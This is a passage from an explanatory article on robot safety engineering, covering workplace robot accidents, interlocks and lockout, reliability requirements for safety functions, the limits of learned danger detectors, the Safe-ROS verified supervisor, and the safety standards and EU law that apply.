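| Emergency stop | Nothing | Somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, and stopping is safe |

A light curtain cannot distinguish a person from a cardboard box, and it doesn't have to, because it stops the robot for both. But it has to stand far enough away:

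distance = approach speed × stopping time + reach

Engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If the robot needs half a second to stop and an outstretched arm adds 0.85 m, the light curtain has to be 1.65 m from the danger. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in that half-second and, with an arm outstretched, can touch the robot while it is still moving.

Two early deaths show how people violate such assumptions. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a Japanese factory worker, jumped over a fence and accidentally activated the robot behind it. Opening the fence would have switched the robot off, but Posch reports that Urada's colleagues did not know this and could only watch until someone cut the power.

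In 1984 an American die-casting worker got past a safety rail, presumably to clean up scrap metal, and the robot trapped him against a steel pole. According to NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, the rail enclosed only two sides of the robot's working area. The entry point had an interlock, but there was no working presence sensor to detect someone who came in another way. The man had taken a robotics course, and fellow workers had warned him about his habit of getting past the rail.

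The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This surely includes climbing over a rail, since such accidents have been happening for more than forty years.

### A closed door and an empty cell

On 5 February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker, rupturing their intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* takes this account from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

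It is unclear why the arm moved. Most likely, closing the door satisfied the interlock, so the control system treated the cell as empty. The door switch would then have been a proxy, like the Tu-204's landing-gear switches, and would have correctly detected a closed door while the worker was still inside. The interlock may even have encouraged the mistake, because a technician who wants to watch the machine run must first close the door, from either inside or outside the cell.

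The most thorough safeguard is lockout, in which the worker disconnects the robot's energy supply and secures the switch with a personal padlock. Nobody else can then start the robot, whatever its software computes.

In OSHA's *Case Study 2*, a worker at a car-parts factory entered a robot's cage through an interlocked gate to free a jammed arm. Opening the gate turned the robot off but did not cut its energy supply. The worker tripped an electric eye, and the robot struck the worker's arm and injected grease into it. The injury is hard to reconcile with the employer's argument that the robot could not move once the gate was open, and that anyone inside would notice the gate closing and the start-up procedure beginning.

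OSHA does not accept an interlocked gate as a substitute for lockout, because the gate is part of the control circuit and the robot still has energy. A US appeals court nevertheless ruled for General Motors, holding that the lockout rule did not apply because the start-up steps, delays and audible warnings gave workers enough notice. OSHA expects such cases to be rare.

A trapped key is quicker to use than a padlock. A worker disables the robot by taking a key from the control panel, then carries the key into the cell. The robot cannot start until the key is back in the panel. This would have protected the worker in 2019, provided there was no spare key and everyone who went in carried a key.

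Manufacturers can also install presence sensors inside the cell and put the reset button outside, out of reach of anyone inside. An outside reset button is not enough by itself. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as they should. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a coworker, unaware that he was still inside, then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. Apparently nothing detected that he was still in the enclosure. The person at the panel needs to be able to see the whole cell, or to tell from a missing key that someone is inside.

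A robot should also not restart just because the cause of a stop is gone. At a water-bottling plant, a strip of plastic was interfering with the sensors of a driverless forklift. A worker reached under the raised forks and removed it without first cutting the power. The forklift started again, brought its forks down and killed him, according to Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019). A sticker on the machine had warned workers to stay clear of the forks.

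According to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks, which all belong to the last step of the order. The plant took a better measure by buying long-handled cutting tools, which let workers remove plastic without reaching under the forks. A forklift that stayed stopped until someone deliberately reset it would have protected even a worker who forgot the tool.

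Some repairs must be done with the power on, because a technician cannot observe a laser malfunctioning while it is off. For such work, industrial robots have a manual mode that limits the arm to 0.25 m/s and lets it move only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position. At that speed, the arm travels about 6 cm in the quarter of a second a person needs to react.

Interlocks are harder to design when robots have to pass through the doors. Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes a welding line whose robots handed parts from cell to cell through sliding safety doors. A 57-year-old technician died there while troubleshooting, pinned between two parts. A door that opens for a robot can also let it reach a person in the next cell, so her safety depended on how somebody had programmed the doors.

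### The 2023 death in South Korea

On 7 November 2023 a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check this one. Police said the robot had apparently identified him as a box of peppers, according to a Yonhap news agency report carried by The Korea Times (2023).

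A police official soon contradicted this. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The robot's sensors detect boxes, and security video indicated that the man had approached it holding a box, which probably triggered the movement. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press report, adds that early evidence suggested human error more than a machine fault. Police were still investigating whether the robot's design was defective.

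If the official is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the mistake was assuming that nobody would be holding one there. Software that recognises people might have prevented the death, but so might a padlock on the power supply or a light curtain, neither of which needs to distinguish a man from a box.

### How a protective function earns credit

When safety engineers estimate the risk a machine poses, they count a protective function as reducing that risk only if it meets requirements for reliability, independence and evidence.

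Standards express the required reliability as a rate. A function at performance level d, which is common for industrial robots, must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years of continuous operation. Tests alone can hardly demonstrate this. To be 95 per cent confident of such a rate, a manufacturer would have to run the function for

ln 20 / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

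without a single dangerous failure. That would take 1,000 robots 125 days. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of simple parts such as relays, and they duplicate the parts that matter most. The rate covers random hardware failures. Software errors are not random in this sense, so the standards control them with strict rules for writing, reviewing and testing the code.

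Independence matters because a single fault can both cause a controller to issue dangerous commands and disable the safeguard meant to stop them, just as a shared cause can disable duplicate sensors together. If a tenth of the controller's dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that also disables the safeguard, the safeguard won't stop that tenth, however reliable it is otherwise.

To show that a robot meets its safety requirements, engineers have to trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test or a proof. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, describes this traceability as crucial for organisations that have to justify using such robots.

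A learned danger detector, such as a network that examines camera images and decides whether a movement would hurt someone, does poorly on all of this. If a person comes within the robot's reach once an hour and the network misses one such case in 1,000, it fails once in 1,000 hours, a thousand times more often than performance level d permits for hardware. Few detectors come close to even that miss rate. RAPT, the anomaly detector for humanoids, missed 28 per cent of anomalies in simulation. The network also tends to share its cameras and computer with the software it is supposed to check.

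Evidence that a robot is safe is the hardest thing to obtain. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to express in formal logic. Pixels and the values inside a network are precise enough, but nobody can say which combinations of them mean that a person is in danger, so they are not a suitable starting point for a proof either. The researchers propose an intermediate description of the scene, in terms of objects, relations and paths, that software can reason about formally. But learned perception has to produce that description, so it may be wrong. They consider complete verification infeasible at present for robots in open environments, and they want run-time checks and fallbacks to compensate for the lack of it.

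Retraining also changes the network, so the manufacturer has to show each time that the earlier test results still apply. The 2021 white paper advises against connecting a learned classifier directly to the motors. It says a simpler program that engineers can analyse, called a governor, should check the classifier's output first.

A learned judge can still help even if designers don't count on it to reduce risk. They can let it trigger additional stops but never cancel one triggered by a certified safeguard. If the machine can stop safely, a hazard the judge misses leaves people no worse protected than they would be without it, and false alarms only waste time.

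### Safe-ROS: a verified supervisor

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a governor of this kind for a four-wheeled inspection robot meant for nuclear sites. The robot runs on ROS, a widely used framework for connecting robot programs. Its navigation software estimates the robot's position and plans its path with methods that nobody has formally verified. A separate safety program has one rule, to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally passes on the speed commands, but replaces them with zero when the safety program requests a stop.

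The team used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove this property of the safety program:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so whenever an obstacle is too close, "stopped" will eventually be true. They also proved that a model of the interceptor outputs zero speed whenever there is a stop request. They then sent the robot around a simulated nuclear store and a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved into its path. The robot stopped every time in the laboratory. In the simulation, the safety program often had to intervene, even after the team adjusted the path planner to keep further from obstacles.

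Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their proofs. The rule requires an immediate stop, but the model checker cannot express time limits, so they proved only that the robot eventually stops. A robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only at speeds up to about 0.29 m/s. The proofs also do not cover perception errors, late messages, motor faults, ROS itself or the operating system. The navigation software and the safety program share one computer and one lidar, although the team wants to separate them in a final version. If the lidar misses an obstacle, the navigation software drives the robot towards it and the safety program does not intervene.

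In the proof, "stopped" means that the safety program has recorded a stop in its own memory, which it does right after sending the stop command. If the cable between the computer and the motors broke, the robot would keep moving even though the proof still held. The interceptor also starts passing on speed commands again as soon as the stop requests end, much as the forklift resumed when its sensors were clear.

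Even a successful stop may leave the robot in a dangerous place, such as a highly radioactive area. The team would like a later version to drive the robot back to the door, which a simple hardware cut-off could not do, but they concede that a cut-off would be enough for the present rule. Safe-ROS is therefore good evidence that engineers can verify the decision logic of a small supervisor, but much weaker evidence that the supervised robot is safe.

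### Standards and law

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell or workplace around it. Part 2 now includes guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, which used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066.

Neither part was written for a machine that falls over when its power fails. ISO has been working on a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, which was still a draft in 2025. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

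UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, lets the developer choose the safeguards. The developer must write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and then monitor indicators that would reveal a false claim or assumption. If the developer assumes that a car meets a pedestrian outside a crosswalk at most once in 1,000 km, and the fleet's records show three encounters in that distance, the developer has to revise the argument even if nobody has been hurt. Uber's operators in Tempe had been reporting pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks before the fatal crash there.

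These standards bind a manufacturer only where a law, a contract or a customer requires them, but the Machinery Regulation is law throughout the EU. As corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex I lists products that need special conformity procedures, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The list includes safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can keep changing. An independent body must assess these components, so a manufacturer cannot approve its own machine-learning system for detecting danger.

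### Physical limits or better judgement

The best argument for physical limits is that they hold whatever the software computes. In REK's July test, an empty zone around the crane, wider than the whole apparatus could fall, would have protected the technicians whether the fault was a false estimate, a false assumption or a coding error. The accidents in robot cells do not weaken this argument, because in the 2019 and 2024 cases, as with the forklift and the greasing robot, the machine still had power while a worker was within its reach. A switch or sensor failed, or a colleague was wrong about where the worker was. All four accidents would have been prevented if the energy supply had been locked off with a padlock.

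Nobody can fence off a kitchen, and a household robot that works only when the family is out is not much use. Designers cannot simply make the robot weak either. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of a robot pressing steadily against a person's chest to 140 newtons, but a robot that helps a 70 kg patient out of bed has to support up to 690 newtons. It can apply that force under the patient's back but must not apply it to the chest, which requires the kind of judgement that safety engineers hesitate to rely on. Force limits also do not prevent injuries from a hot pan or a knife, which can cut with only a few newtons.

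A speed limit helps less with a humanoid than with a robot arm, because a humanoid can fall. The H1 has only about 6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s, but a fall releases about 415 joules.

The second argument shows that physical limits are not enough in a home, but it does not make the software more reliable. The 2021 white paper recommends the strongest available verification where physical controls are impossible, so the software has to meet a higher standard without the fence. Until it does, designers can go back to the first step of the order and build a smaller robot. A 20 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.5 m above the floor releases about 98 joules in a fall, less than a quarter of the H1's figure. It could fetch towels and clear the table but not lift the patient.
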